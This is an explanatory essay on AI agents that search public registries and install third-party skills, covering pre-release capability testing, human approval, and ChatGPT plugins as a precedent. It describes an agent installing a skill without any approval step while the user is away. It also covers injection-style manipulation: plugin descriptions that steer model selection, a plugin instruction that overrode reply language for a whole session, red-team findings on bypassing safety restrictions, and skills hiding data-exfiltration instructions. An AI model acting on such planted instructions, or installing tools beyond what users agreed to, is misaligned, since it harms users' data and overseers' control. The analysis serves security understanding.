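# AI agents that find and install third-party skills on their own

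## How an agent comes to install a skill that no person chose

AI agents built on language models can add to their own abilities in the middle of a task. An agent that doesn't know how to do something can search a public collection, pick a set of instructions that a stranger wrote, download it and follow it. A person may approve the choice, or may have given a general permission earlier and never see it. The practice is new. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the usual format for such instructions in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December.

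### Agents, harnesses, tools and skills

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads what has happened so far, chooses an action such as running a command, sees the result, and chooses again. The model only produces text, so a separate program, called the harness, carries out the actions and selects the text the model sees at each turn. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode are harnesses for programming work.

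A tool is a function that the harness offers to the model, such as a web search or a database query. An outside program called an MCP server can also provide tools, using the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard introduced in November 2024. A skill is simpler than a tool. It is a folder with a text file named SKILL.md, which contains a name, a short description and instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and reference files.

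According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a tool specifies what can be done, while a skill adds when to do it, in what order, what tends to go wrong and how to tell that the work is finished. The survey represents a skill as a triple, S = (M, R, C), where M is the main instruction document, R is the set of extra resources, and C is the conditions under which the skill applies. R can be nearly empty, in which case the skill is only advice, but if R contains scripts, the skill also brings new code.

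Harnesses show the model a skill's contents in stages. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a design in which the harness starts a session by putting only the name and description of each installed skill into the system prompt, the text that the model sees before the user's first message. The model reads the body of SKILL.md if it judges from the description that the skill fits the task, and it opens further files only as needed. It can also run a skill's scripts without reading them. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents that includes a Python script for extracting form fields.

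Giving the model only a skill's description until the full instructions are needed saves a lot of text. *@Skills* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that each description took 50 to 280 tokens (the word fragments that models process) on one working setup, while the median skill body in its collection was 921 words long. This approach also makes installing a skill separate from loading it. Installing saves the skill where the harness will find it, and loading gives the model its instructions. A skill can sit on disk unread for months and then load because its description happens to match a request.

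The last piece is the registry, a public, searchable list of skills, tools, servers or agents. The example below uses skills.sh, a registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel.

### One request, step by step

Vercel's *find-skills* is a skill for finding other skills. Someone has to install it first, unless the harness includes it. After that, the agent can use it without the user mentioning skills, because its description covers any question of the form "how do I do X". The steps here follow the April 2026 version.

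Suppose a user asks how to make a React app faster, which is one of Vercel's examples. React is a widely used library for building web interfaces. The model matches the question to the description of find-skills and loads the skill's body. Following its instructions, the model identifies the domain and the specific task, and considers whether the task is common enough for a skill to exist.

The agent next checks the leaderboard on skills.sh, which ranks skills by total installs. It should run a search, with the command `npx skills find react performance`, only if the leaderboard does not cover the need. (An older copy of Vercel's *find skills* had no leaderboard step before the search.) For React, the leaderboard would probably be enough, since the instructions name one of Vercel's own repositories as a top source of React skills.

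The agent then checks the skill's quality. Vercel instructs it to prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs and to be cautious about those with fewer than 100. It should also be sceptical if the source repository has fewer than 100 stars, which users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to show approval, and it should trust official publishers such as Vercel, Anthropic and Microsoft over unknown authors. These checks measure popularity and reputation, and none of them requires the agent to read the skill it is about to recommend. Popularity can be manipulated, and Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* describes rules for filtering out attempts to game the ranking. According to Vercel's *Documentation*, the ranking is based on anonymous data that the install command sends back. An agent that installs a skill runs the same command, so it presumably raises the count that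 the next agent checks.

Now the agent turns to the user. It presents the skill's name and purpose, the install count and source, the install command, and a link for reading more. If the user wants to proceed, the agent can do the installing, with this command:

`npx skills add <owner/repo@skill> -g -y`

The `-g` flag puts the skill in the user's home directory, which makes it available in every project instead of only the current one. With `-y`, the command skips all of its own confirmation prompts, as Vercel's *skills*, the guide to the command, explains. The same command, with both flags, was still in a newer version that Mondoo's *find-skills* (2026), a security scan, examined on 21 August.

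The agent asks the user only once, after it has chosen a skill and before it installs it. The instructions don't tell the agent to ask before it searches, and the user may not hear about the candidates it rejected. The offer includes a link to the skill but not its text. If the user says yes, the agent doesn't ask whether to install the skill for all projects, and the user isn't asked again when the model loads it in an unrelated project a month later.

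That single question is also a weak safeguard, because it exists only in the instructions that the model is supposed to follow. The install command can't check whether anyone agreed, and with `-y` it runs either way. Depending on the product and its settings, the harness may also ask for confirmation before running the command, which would block the install until someone approved it.

In Claude Code, the new skill takes effect without a restart. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes how the program watches the skills folders and picks up additions during the session, though the user has to type a reload command if the skills folder did not exist when the session started. The React skill's advice can therefore shape the answer to the question that led the agent to look for it.

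### How many skills there are

Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, the front page of skills.sh, listed 1,522,971 skills on 23 September 2026. The most installed was find-skills, with 3.5 million installs, almost three times as many as the runner-up. A Vercel skill for React performance, the one that would probably come up in the example above, had 737,000. One person can account for several of these installs.

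Other counts are far lower. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported more than 700,000 skills on a registry named SkillsMP, more than 300,000 on SkillNet and about 90,000 on skills.sh. Growth may explain much of the gap between that skills.sh figure and September's, or skills.sh may have changed what it counts. In July 2026, Yin and colleagues crawled the public repositories behind the registries and found 56,804 skill folders in 1,133 repositories.

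Duplicates account for some of the spread between these totals, none of which is a count of distinct skills. Anyone can copy a skill into another repository, and the copy can get its own entry. For example, ByteDance's agent system DeerFlow contains a copy of Vercel's *find-skills* that has a separate page on skills.sh, marked with its origin. Vercel does merge install counts when one owner's skill appears under several names. But duplicates cannot explain all of the spread, because the 56,804 folders also include mirrors and repeated copies, so that crawl must have reached fewer places.

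Yin and colleagues classified a random sample of 100 skills by purpose. About 30% were for software engineering, 25% for creative production, 16% for writing and 15% for design, with each figure uncertain by about 10 percentage points. Of the sample, 42% needed an account with an outside service. Many of these exist because a company wants agents to operate its product. Cloudflare, Stripe and Sentry, among others, publish skills that teach an agent to use their command-line programs, which is less work than maintaining an MCP server.

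By any of these counts, there are too many skills to install in advance. Every installed description takes up room in the system prompt and draws some of the model's attention away from the others. Yin and colleagues estimate that a harness can reliably trigger fewer than a hundred skills. They inferred that limit from other research on how models follow instructions rather than measuring it, and they are promoting an alternative to installation, so the exact figure is somewhat doubtful. Still, it seems right that triggering becomes less reliable as more skills are installed, which gives agents a reason to search for a skill when a task calls for it. Their search methods range from keyword matching to trained retrieval models.

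### Four degrees of autonomy

How much of the choice falls to the agent depends on the arrangement, and four are in use.

- A person picks and installs. Nous Research, which makes the harness Hermes Agent, puts an install button beside skills on its website. As Nous Research's *Skills System* describes it, a dialog then names the skill and its source, and cancelling it leaves everything as it was. The skill becomes available in new sessions.
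- The agent suggests and a person agrees. This is find-skills as Vercel wrote it. The person still decides, but about a candidate that the agent selected, on the facts that the agent presents.
- The agent installs under a standing permission. A person has allowed a whole class of actions beforehand, say the running of shell commands, and the agent uses that permission for an install that nobody looks at individually. The `-y` flag suits this arrangement, and Vercel recommends it for automated software pipelines, where no person is present to answer. Hermes Agent has a similar default for skills that the agent writes itself: it saves them without asking unless the user turns on an approval setting.
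- The agent reads a skill from the network without installing it. Vercel's command has a variant, `npx skills use`, that copies the files to a temporary folder and turns them into a prompt. Yin and colleagues built a protocol around the same idea, in which the user or the agent names a path, the skill's text comes in, and the agent follows it there and then.

Reading a skill without installing it leaves the least behind of the four ways, since nothing but a cached copy remains for the next session. It is also the hardest to notice, because no new entry appears in the skills folder and checks tied to the install command never run. Any agent that can fetch a web page and read a file can do it. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a skill fetched this way is remote text that an agent will act on, and that indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent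 reads, uses the same channel. They recommend records of origin and human review, but say that the risk remains.

A delay between installing and using a skill, like the one after a website install in Hermes Agent, gives a person some time to inspect the skill, but products are removing this delay. In *OpenCode Reloaded* (September 2026), Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, describes version 2 of its harness. The agent can edit its own configuration, connect an MCP server or write a plugin, and the change takes effect immediately in every open session. It can also build a tool and call it in the same turn.

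Anomaly illustrates this with a user who asks the agent to write a blog post while he goes outside. The agent drafts the post and makes itself a tool for counting words. It then uses a shell command to install grill-me, the second most popular skill on skills.sh at the time, loads it, and builds another tool that estimates reading time. The example includes no approval step. It shows that a harness now on the market can install and use a stranger's skill within one session, and that its makers consider it ordinary for the user to be away. Because this is an illustration in a company announcement, it does not establish what approvals OpenCode requires by default.

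Before release, a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities with whatever tools and skills the testers gave it. How should anyone judge what that model can do once it can add skills written after the test? And when an agent finds a skill that would help, should a person have to approve it? If so, should approval happen at the search, the installation, the loading, or the first action the agent takes on the skill's instructions?

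## The main views on assessing and approving self-installed skills

A developer decides what to test before releasing a model, and the company or person running an agent decides whether it may install new skills without asking. Little of the writing on either decision is specifically about self-installed skills. Some positions come from safety policies for models in general, others come from product manuals, and a few companies show their position only through what their products do.

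### What a test before release should cover

Testers measure how well a model can do a dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network, with the tools and skills they supply. After release, an agent can also draw on a growing registry of skills. People disagree about how much the registry adds to the model's ability to do the task.

One view is that a skill adds almost nothing to what a capable model can already do. A skill is mostly text in which someone who knew how to do a job wrote down the steps. Much of that knowledge was already public, in manuals and forum posts that were in the model's training data or that it could look up. If the model could have worked out the steps itself, the skill saves time and prevents mistakes but doesn't let the model do anything new, so a thorough test of the model would also cover the skill.

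Anthropic comes closest to this view. *Improving skill-creator* divides skills into two kinds. "Encoded preference" skills arrange steps that Claude can already perform into the order a particular team wants, for example when reviewing a confidentiality agreement against set criteria. "Capability uplift" skills help Claude do something that it can't do alone, or can't do consistently. Anthropic expects uplift skills to become less necessary as models improve. Skill writers can check for this by running a skill's tests without the skill; if the model passes, it may have absorbed the technique. Anthropic suggests that a plain description of the desired result may eventually be enough. But it doesn't conclude that developers need to test only the model, and its definition of uplift implies that some skills add ability today.

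Others also suspect that skills are a stopgap. Richard Seroter, who writes a blog on software architecture, thinks people need skills only when the model's knowledge has a specific and perhaps temporary gap (*You can just find and use agent skills mid-session*, 2026). *Building an internal agent* describes an engineer's work at the company Imprint. The engineer first suspected that prompts and tools might be enough without skills, and later came to see skills as useful. But the first benefit listed is better use of the limited text a model can attend to, which is a gain in efficiency and does little to show that skills let an agent do more than it could with prompts and tools.

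One reply is that some facts are in no model's training data. BuidlGuidl's *Evaluating agent skills* gives the example of Ponder, a tool for indexing blockchain data. A model's training already covers indexing, but not the fact that version 0.7 renamed the software package, or which file holds the addresses in BuidlGuidl's own starter kit. *SKILLS* (2026), a study of language models in telecommunications operations, found the same pattern. Skills helped most where a task depended on the operator's own rules, such as how much weight each tier of customer gets, and less where the model could find the answer in the interface's description or already did well.

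Someone who thinks testing the model is enough can answer these examples fairly easily. An agent with web access could find the new package name in the release notes, so testers should give it web access. A company's customer tiers don't affect whether a model is dangerous. Skills that contain scripts or previously unwritten specialist knowledge are harder to reconcile with this view. A capable model might be able to write the same script, but perhaps not within the task's time and budget.

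The developers' safety policies try to account for the gap in advance in two ways. The first is elicitation, in which testers try to get a model's best performance so that a test doesn't understate its ability. The second is a margin for whatever the testers missed. In the notation above, the claim is that C(M, T₀ + R) stays below C(M, T*) plus the margin, where T* is the best toolset the testers can put together.

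In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google seeks to test models with "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". Scaffolding is everything built around a model to improve its performance without retraining, such as the harness, prompts and workflows. Inference compute is the computing power the model can use while it works. Google's stated aim is to assess the systems that people will likely build with the model, as well as the model itself. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to be reached before a model becomes dangerous. If the dangerous level were 100 on some scale and the alert threshold were 80, the 20 points between them would be a buffer for improvements that arrive before the next full assessment. If progress seems to be using up the buffer, Google may test more often or move the threshold.

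This position is stronger than it may look, because it requires only that all the skills strangers write add less, together, than the buffer. Nobody has to predict which skills those will be. Google also acknowledges that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk, and it treats this as a reason for conservative tests. A skill is arguably just another way to augment a model, and testers could load the best skills available.

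Google's policy is weak on what triggers a new assessment. It ties a further full assessment mainly to a new version of the model with meaningful new capabilities, and a newly popular skill is not a new model version. Google says it also draws on outside evaluations and monitoring after release, so it could still notice such a skill, but a new skill would not by itself trigger any step in the policy.

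OpenAI has been more explicit about the limits of a single test. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a frontier model can do, a line highlighted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* on the commentary site ailabwatch. The framework is OpenAI's policy on severe risks, which it defines as risks of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A lower bound is a good reason to add a margin, but it doesn't help anyone choose the size of that margin, because it doesn't show how far the model's true capability might exceed the measurement.

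In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* put the Astra model in the "Critical" class for cybersecurity because of what it can do "with the right tools and access". So OpenAI, too, judges a model together with its tools and access. The policy may change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising it.

Assessing models more often also shortens the period a margin has to cover. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all models publicly deployed at the time. A model released in spring is therefore reviewed again by autumn, using what Anthropic has learned since. The margin then has to cover a few months of new skills instead of those that appear over the model's whole commercial life. This works only if the people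 preparing the report look at what agents are installing, which the schedule alone doesn't ensure.

The remaining view is that a test with a fixed toolset measures the wrong thing, because the released system is the model plus whatever it can fetch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a combination of model, harness and scaffold. By that description, an agent that has installed ten skills since the test is a different system from the one the testers examined, even though the model hasn't changed.

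Published work supports a milder version of this view. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a deployment may acquire new tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which makes the earlier findings incomplete. It adds that an improvement can look modest on a general benchmark and still matter a great deal in a particular setting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends release criteria that match an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of the field it works in and the range of capabilities it can exercise, and it applies the same discipline to updating and withdrawing a system. To conclude that the earlier findings are wrong, and not just incomplete, one would have to add that an agent with access to an open registry has no fixed range of capabilities to match the criteria to.

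I think the best argument for the stronger charge concerns who writes skills and why.

People write skills for jobs that models do badly, so new skills tend to address the weaknesses that made a model look safe in testing. A safety margin estimated from the skills available at the time of the test could then be too small where it matters most. However, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also points out that a harness and scaffold are not enough to make a competent agent, because performance depends on the underlying model as well. Testing the model is therefore still informative, whatever the agent later installs.

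People who want to test the whole system need a way to keep up as the agent adds skills, and one method is to measure each skill individually. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) runs an agent on the same tasks with and without a skill, holds any other skills fixed, and reports the difference as "Skill Lift". This measures quality, so testers would have to adapt it to look for danger. The result also depends heavily on the tasks, which the paper recommends that skill authors write while they build the skill. Someone who writes a dangerous skill is unlikely to supply a test that reveals the danger.

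### Whether a person should approve each skill

Seroter makes a practical case for letting agents fetch skills as they go, so that work continues "without ever breaking flow". Installing many skills in advance uses tokens and, in his experience, confuses the agent. Installing only the right ones before each session would require knowing where the session was heading, which he says he never does. So he asked Google's Antigravity harness to find a skill in the middle of a session, and the skill was active as soon as it arrived. He also built a "seed skill" that outlines Google Cloud's databases and downloads the detailed skill for one of them only when the conversation turns to that database.

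Seroter doesn't argue for removing human approval, though. When he asked for the best skills for the Go programming language, the agent offered three options and he chose the one whose creator he knew. His seed skill draws on a single Google repository, and he warns readers to be careful about loading random skills. The case for fetching skills without any approval also depends on the claim that asking for approval causes more trouble than it prevents.

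Yin and colleagues go further in that direction. They argue that installation deters people from trying skills at all, because even a one-off experiment leaves something permanent to manage. Under their protocol for reading skills without installing them, a reference to an online skill normally follows the publisher's current text. They reject fixing the reference to one version because, they argue, frozen instructions for a changing service offer "only the appearance of safety". Their approach is reasonable if the main danger is out-of-date advice, but less reassuring if the danger is the publisher, who could change the text after a person has read it and before the agent follows it.

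Some companies' products imply a similar view. In Anomaly's OpenCode demonstration, an agent installed a skill while the user was outside. Anomaly introduces the feature with a complaint about the tiny interruption of reloading software: "the gulf between even the most negligible of impediments and none whatsoever is infinite". It would be unfair to read this as a policy on approval. Replit, an online programming service with its own agent, lists a skill that teaches the agent to find and install other skills "on your behalf".

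One argument for requiring a person's approval is that a skill has lasting effects. Unlike an approved command, which runs once, a skill is an instruction that the agent will follow later, possibly in a session where nobody remembers installing it. pnpm, a program that installs code libraries, makes no library's skills available to an agent until a person approves them, and the *Agent Skills* part of its manual gives this reason. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues that installation gives a skill lasting authority to direct the agent without confirmation of each action, even though the user has agreed only to copy some files.

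Users cannot rely on a skill's allowed-tools field for a full account of what the skill may do because, as *Beyond Maliciousness* notes, the field is only an optional list of tools approved in advance. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) therefore recommends treating a stranger's skill like any other software dependency. Someone should read the instructions, scripts, reference files and any outside links, and check each against the skill's stated purpose. Links need particular care because their content can change after the person has decided to trust the skill.

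*Beyond Maliciousness* cites a study of 31,132 skills in which about one in four had a vulnerability pattern and one in twenty showed likely malicious intent, so there is some reason to review skills before using them. The main text of a typical skill takes perhaps four minutes to read. That is tolerable for a skill used all year, but much less so when an agent fetches several per task.

A lower-effort approach is to try the skill before deciding whether to keep it. Vonk (2026), in *I pasted the skill instead of installing it*, describes copying a skill's text into a session, watching how the replies changed and deciding within ten minutes not to keep it. This is a good way to judge whether a skill is useful, but it offers little protection against a malicious one, which can do its damage during the trial.

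Other people doubt that user approval will achieve much. To someone who has just asked for a faster app, a prompt in the middle of the job is an obstacle. If most people click "yes" without reading, protection has to come instead from vetted lists of skills and from limits on what an agent can do, whichever skill it is following.

Some companies already offer lists of vetted skills. Replit audits the skills in its own picker and tells users to review skills from elsewhere before installing them. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, runs three sets of checks on its skills before publishing them. The first looks for security problems such as hidden instructions and data leaks, the second looks for overlap with other skills, and the third runs an agent with and without the skill in an isolated environment. Neither company justifies its checks by claiming that users approve skills too readily, but the checks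 imply some doubt about users, or at least a wish to spare them the work.

Another argument for limiting agents' actions holds even if people read every prompt carefully. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) identified 705 skills that had clean scans but instructed the agent to take a forbidden type of action, such as downloading code and running it immediately. Most came from one publisher that uses the same install step across its products. The cases the study examined were ordinary installers and routine operations, so the scans weren't wrong about them. A scan can establish that a skill looks harmless, but whether an agent should run downloaded code on a hospital's computer depends on the hospital.

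*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) lists eight requirements for a defensible deployment, including scanning skills when they are admitted, monitoring for manipulated descriptions, containing skills while they run and logging every change. The list does not include prompting the user for approval, although one item, a release gate, could involve a human reviewer. The paper argues that a system that creates, retrieves and combines skills automatically must also audit those operations automatically.

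All of this assumes that the automatic checks work. *After the Party* (2026), a study of the ClawHub registry, cautions that having a scanner doesn't show that its verdicts are valid, and proposes comparing them with labels that people assigned independently. Until someone makes that comparison for a given registry, "vetted" may mean only that a scanner has run on the skill.

### Why the two disputes are separable

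A skill can be worth refusing even if it adds no ability. For example, a skill for tidying contracts might tell the agent to email each draft to an outside address. Any current agent can send an email, so the skill would score zero on a test of uplift. Conversely, a skill for filling in PDF forms might greatly improve an agent without worrying anyone.

Yin and colleagues believe that skills add knowledge ("A model knows what the world knows; a skill adds what it doesn't") and want agents to use them freely. pnpm requires approval because skills persist and may include scripts, a reason that would hold even if skills added no ability. Vonk repeats the opinion of Theo, who makes videos about software, that the vast majority of skill collections are "slop", but still thinks it is worth looking at a skill before keeping it.

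User approval and the developer's assessment of misuse also protect different people. Careful approval protects the user from bad skills, but it doesn't protect others from a user who wants the agent to be dangerous, because that user will approve dangerous skills. An approval prompt therefore can't replace the developer's assessment.

A vetted list could help with both if the harness enforced it. It would fix the contents of R, so testers could try the model with everything on the list, or at least with the most worrying entries. But this works only if users can't get around the list, and Vonk needed only copy and paste to do so.

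### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement turns on matters of fact, five of them in particular.

- Do agents find good skills? If they usually miss the right one, a registry full of powerful skills changes little in practice, and fetching on demand loses much of its appeal. Knowing when to leave a skill alone matters too: *Skill-Use* (2026) found that the models best at following skills can be the worst at ignoring those that don't apply.
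- How much does a skill add once the agent has it? The answer probably varies by type. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) separates skills that encode conventions, which a capable model can often do without, from those that supply specific knowledge or tools, and cites a benchmark in which curated skills raised the average pass rate by more than 16 percentage points. A gain near zero would vindicate testing the model alone.
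- Does the gain resemble the gain from scaffolding? Testers already know how to include scaffolding in their assessments. If skills behave in the same way, much of that experience carries over, but if they act more like new knowledge, it may be a poor guide.
- Can anyone bound the gain in advance? A safety margin needs a size, and a developer has to choose it before most of the relevant skills exist. This is the main point between those who trust a margin and those who want to keep testing the whole system.
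- Do people decide well when asked? If they read what they approve and refuse bad skills, a prompt is worth the interruption. If they agree to nearly everything, it mostly moves the blame onto the user.

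## ChatGPT plugins and the GPT Store as an early case

OpenAI tried a more limited form of this in March 2023, when it introduced plugins that let ChatGPT use other companies' services. A user switched on a few plugins, and the model decided when to use each one. OpenAI closed the system 13 months later in favour of custom GPTs, which it is now replacing with a new kind of plugin. These designs differ in how they divide the choice of tools between the user and the model.

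### How a 2023 plugin worked

A plugin linked ChatGPT to a program on the developer's server, such as the travel site Kayak's flight search. The developer published a manifest, a short file with the plugin's name and two descriptions, one for people browsing the plugin store and one for the model. A separate file listed the requests the server accepted and the data each request needed.

*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) describes how ChatGPT used a plugin that a user had enabled. ChatGPT first added the plugin's description and a list of the requests it accepted to the text the model saw. If a user who had enabled Kayak's plugin then asked for a cheap flight to Rome, the model judged from the description whether the question called for the plugin. If it did, the model chose the flight-search request and filled in the destination and dates, and ChatGPT sent these to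 Kayak's server. The model then turned the server's answer into a reply. ChatGPT could also send details the user hadn't typed, such as the user's country and state.

Users chose which plugins to enable when they started a conversation. According to a guide from MIT Sloan, they could use at most three in one session, and the model might use none of them. The model picked only from the plugins the user had enabled and never searched the hundreds in the store.

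### What OpenAI tested and what got through

Before releasing plugins, OpenAI had staff and outside experts red-team them, which means trying to make the system misbehave. According to OpenAI's launch post, the testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information sent to them. OpenAI used the findings to design restrictions and to justify a gradual release. It also warned that plugins might increase what fraudsters and other abusers could do, but it gave no figure for this uplift.

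The first plugins came from only twelve companies. By 6 June 2023 the store had 268 plugins, most of them added after OpenAI's initial launch. Testing each plugin alone would have been feasible, but testing every set of three would not, because 268 plugins make more than three million such sets.

OpenAI put tighter limits on the two plugins it ran itself. Its web browser could fetch pages but couldn't submit forms, and its code interpreter had no internet access. For other companies' plugins, it relied on rules and a review before listing. One rule required a confirmation step for requests that might change a user's data. The Financial Times (2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety expert on the red team, still thought plugins risked a world where humans were "out of the loop".

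Iqbal and colleagues read the manifests and request lists of all 268 plugins, then installed the suspicious ones and tried them in ChatGPT. They called OpenAI's review process "frail". For example, the store had two pairs of duplicate plugins. In one pair, different developers hosted the same code under the same name.

Iqbal and colleagues found 35 plugins, about one in eight, that could harvest user data. One of these, PDF Exporter, turned conversations into documents. In a test, it received login credentials that appeared in the conversation, although its privacy policy said it collected no personal information. Another plugin, ChatSSHPlug, managed remote servers and asked users for their passwords or private keys. Iqbal and colleagues stress that bugs or poor practice may explain what they saw, and they did not show that any developer meant to attack users.

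Their findings on selection matter more for agents that choose their own skills. Expedia's description told the model to "ALWAYS" use its plugin for "ANY" travel question. The researchers enabled it beside two other travel plugins and asked about travel, and ChatGPT sent the questions to Expedia without asking which service they preferred. This doesn't prove that the capital letters did it, since the model may have favoured Expedia because the company is well known. Two other cases are harder to explain by fame:

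- Lexi Shopper, which recommends products from Amazon, mentioned Amazon in its description. ChatGPT sent it shopping questions even when the user had asked for no third-party service.
- Tira, a beauty shop, had its own plugin. When the user also enabled Jio, a plugin from another company that covered the same shop, ChatGPT used Jio even though the user had asked for Tira.

A plugin could also affect a conversation without the model calling it. AMZPRO, which helps people write product descriptions, contained an instruction to reply in English. With AMZPRO enabled, ChatGPT answered in English when the user wrote in another language, and kept doing so for the rest of the session. All enabled plugins shared one conversation, so the instruction also applied outside AMZPRO's own tasks.

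Another weakness of review was that a plugin could change afterwards. OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed. When a developer submitted a new version, the store marked it "unverified" with a red shield. According to the OpenAI forum thread *Plugin review status is causing lots of confusion*, some users took the shield as a danger sign and uninstalled the plugin. One participant suggested that OpenAI keep the approved version running until it had checked the new one. Another replied that this wouldn't work, because developers could change the code on their own servers.

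When Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings, OpenAI thanked them but concluded that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed. At least one plugin developer had separately told OpenAI about a problem that only the company could fix, and it had not done so.

### Custom GPTs and the return of the choice to the user

Plugins never became very popular. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they lacked "product market fit", meaning too few people wanted them as they were, and OpenAI took them off the ChatGPT home screen in November 2023, as Gizmodo reported. OpenAI stopped new installations and new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and let existing conversations run until 9 April, according to the forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. OpenAI gave the popularity of the replacement as its reason and did not cite safety.

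OpenAI replaced plugins with custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for one purpose with instructions, reference files and selected tools. It introduced GPTs in November 2023 and opened the GPT Store in January 2024. The store soon held hundreds of thousands of GPTs, compared with a little more than 1,000 plugins at the end of the plugin beta.

With GPTs, the user chose the extension. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* describes how a person opens a GPT by browsing the store or following a link. On the web, a person can also type @ and a GPT's name to bring it into an existing conversation. A GPT may include "actions", which connect it to outside services much as the old plugins did. The model still decides when to call them, but only within the GPT that the user opened. The store could therefore grow to hundreds of thousands of entries without making the model's choice any harder.

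This removed most of the competition between descriptions but made the system less convenient. Timms (2026), in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, recalls that users of the 2023 system could enable three plugins at once and have ChatGPT chain them together, while each GPT was "its own silo". Timms sells an email product that connects to ChatGPT, so he has a commercial interest in integrations, but his complaint follows from the way GPTs were designed.

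When a GPT sends data to an outside service, OpenAI doesn't audit how that service stores or uses it. OpenAI may ask the user to approve a request before sending it, depending on the GPT and the action, and it tells people to use only GPTs whose services they trust.

OpenAI plans to retire GPTs in most Enterprise workspaces on 11 December 2026, and in certain government workspaces and approved exceptions on 11 February 2027. The change affects all ChatGPT plans, according to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, but the detailed dates are for Enterprise customers.

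### Suggestion, connection and consent in 2026

OpenAI returned to extensions that the model can select, but added steps between finding one and using it. In 2025 it introduced apps, which connect ChatGPT to outside services, and that December it opened the app directory to outside developers (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). According to VentureBeat, users called an app by typing its name after @ or picking it from a menu. In July 2026 OpenAI replaced the app directory with a plugin directory (Tech Dev Notes, *Official release notes (2026-07-09)*, 2026). These new plugins are bundles that can hold apps, skills or both.

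ChatGPT can now suggest a plugin that the user hasn't thought of. Sizov (2026), in *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків*, reported from OpenAI's September developer conference that ChatGPT would suggest an app when it recognised that one could help with the user's task. Since August, OpenAI has ranked its recommendations by how much people keep using a plugin after installing it, according to a release note copied in Tech Dev Notes' *Improved plugin discovery (web + mobile)* (2026). Continued use is probably harder to inflate than the install counts on skills.sh, but it still measures whether people find a plugin useful, and a useful plugin can mishandle data.

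The user then installs the plugin and, if it needs an outside account, signs in and reviews the access it requests. After that, ChatGPT automatically uses the plugin when it is relevant, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. In a company, an administrator can install a plugin for everyone, so the person using it may not have chosen it.

A separate setting governs what an app may do once the model calls it. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists four levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. "Allow low-risk actions" applies unless another setting overrides it. "Allow all actions" is available only for some apps and accounts, and OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk. Financial trades need confirmation each time, whatever the user has allowed before.

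These settings cover an app's data access and actions. A plugin that contains only skills has no app to connect, so the settings presumably don't stop its instructions from loading. Once installed, such a plugin is much like a skill that loads because its description matches a request.

An enabled app may also draw on relevant parts of the user's conversations and on ChatGPT's saved memories, and may see the user's approximate location. In OpenAI's example, a design app making a flyer for a dog-walking business learns about the business from memory without the user mentioning it.

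OpenAI's current rules for developers address several of the problems that Iqbal and colleagues found. A tool's description must not try to influence the model to choose it over another plugin's tools or recommend overly broad triggering, which would rule out Expedia's 2023 wording. The rules also ban copycats and impersonation, and OpenAI rejects submissions from people or businesses whose identity it hasn't verified. The directory still lists Termalin, a plugin for running commands on remote servers, but according to its description in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Plugins*, it uses short-lived certificates instead of pasted keys and lets users restrict it to chosen commands.

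Later changes are still a problem. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, ChatGPT automatically picks up changes that a developer makes to an MCP server after publication, so the server may do things that its reviewer never approved.

### What carries over to agents that search

In 2023, ChatGPT chose among at most three plugins that the user had enabled, normally from a store that OpenAI reviewed. An agent with a search skill such as find-skills searches an open registry and makes its own shortlist. The table shows who makes each choice.

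| Arrangement | Who decides what is available to the model | Who decides when to use it | Source of the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins, 2023–24 | The user, up to three per session | The model | A store reviewed by OpenAI, with about 1,000 plugins at the end |
| Custom GPTs | The user, by opening one | The user; the model decides on actions inside it | Hundreds of thousands of GPTs |
| Plugins, 2026 | The user or an administrator, sometimes after a suggestion | The model or the user | A directory reviewed by OpenAI |
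| Agent with a search skill | The agent, with or without the user's agreement | The model | An open registry, with about 1.5 million listings on skills.sh |

The lesson about descriptions applies most directly to agents that find their own skills. If developers gain users whenever a model picks their extension, they have a reason to write descriptions that the model will pick. With three plugins enabled, the worst outcome was that the wrong one answered. When an agent searches a registry, such a description can beat every other listing on the topic. OpenAI can reject a description that breaks its rules, but a skill's author can publish in a public repository without anyone's approval.

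The lesson from AMZPRO also applies to skills, perhaps more strongly, because every installed skill's description is in the model's context in every session. Reviewing skills one at a time would miss problems that appear only when two of them load together.

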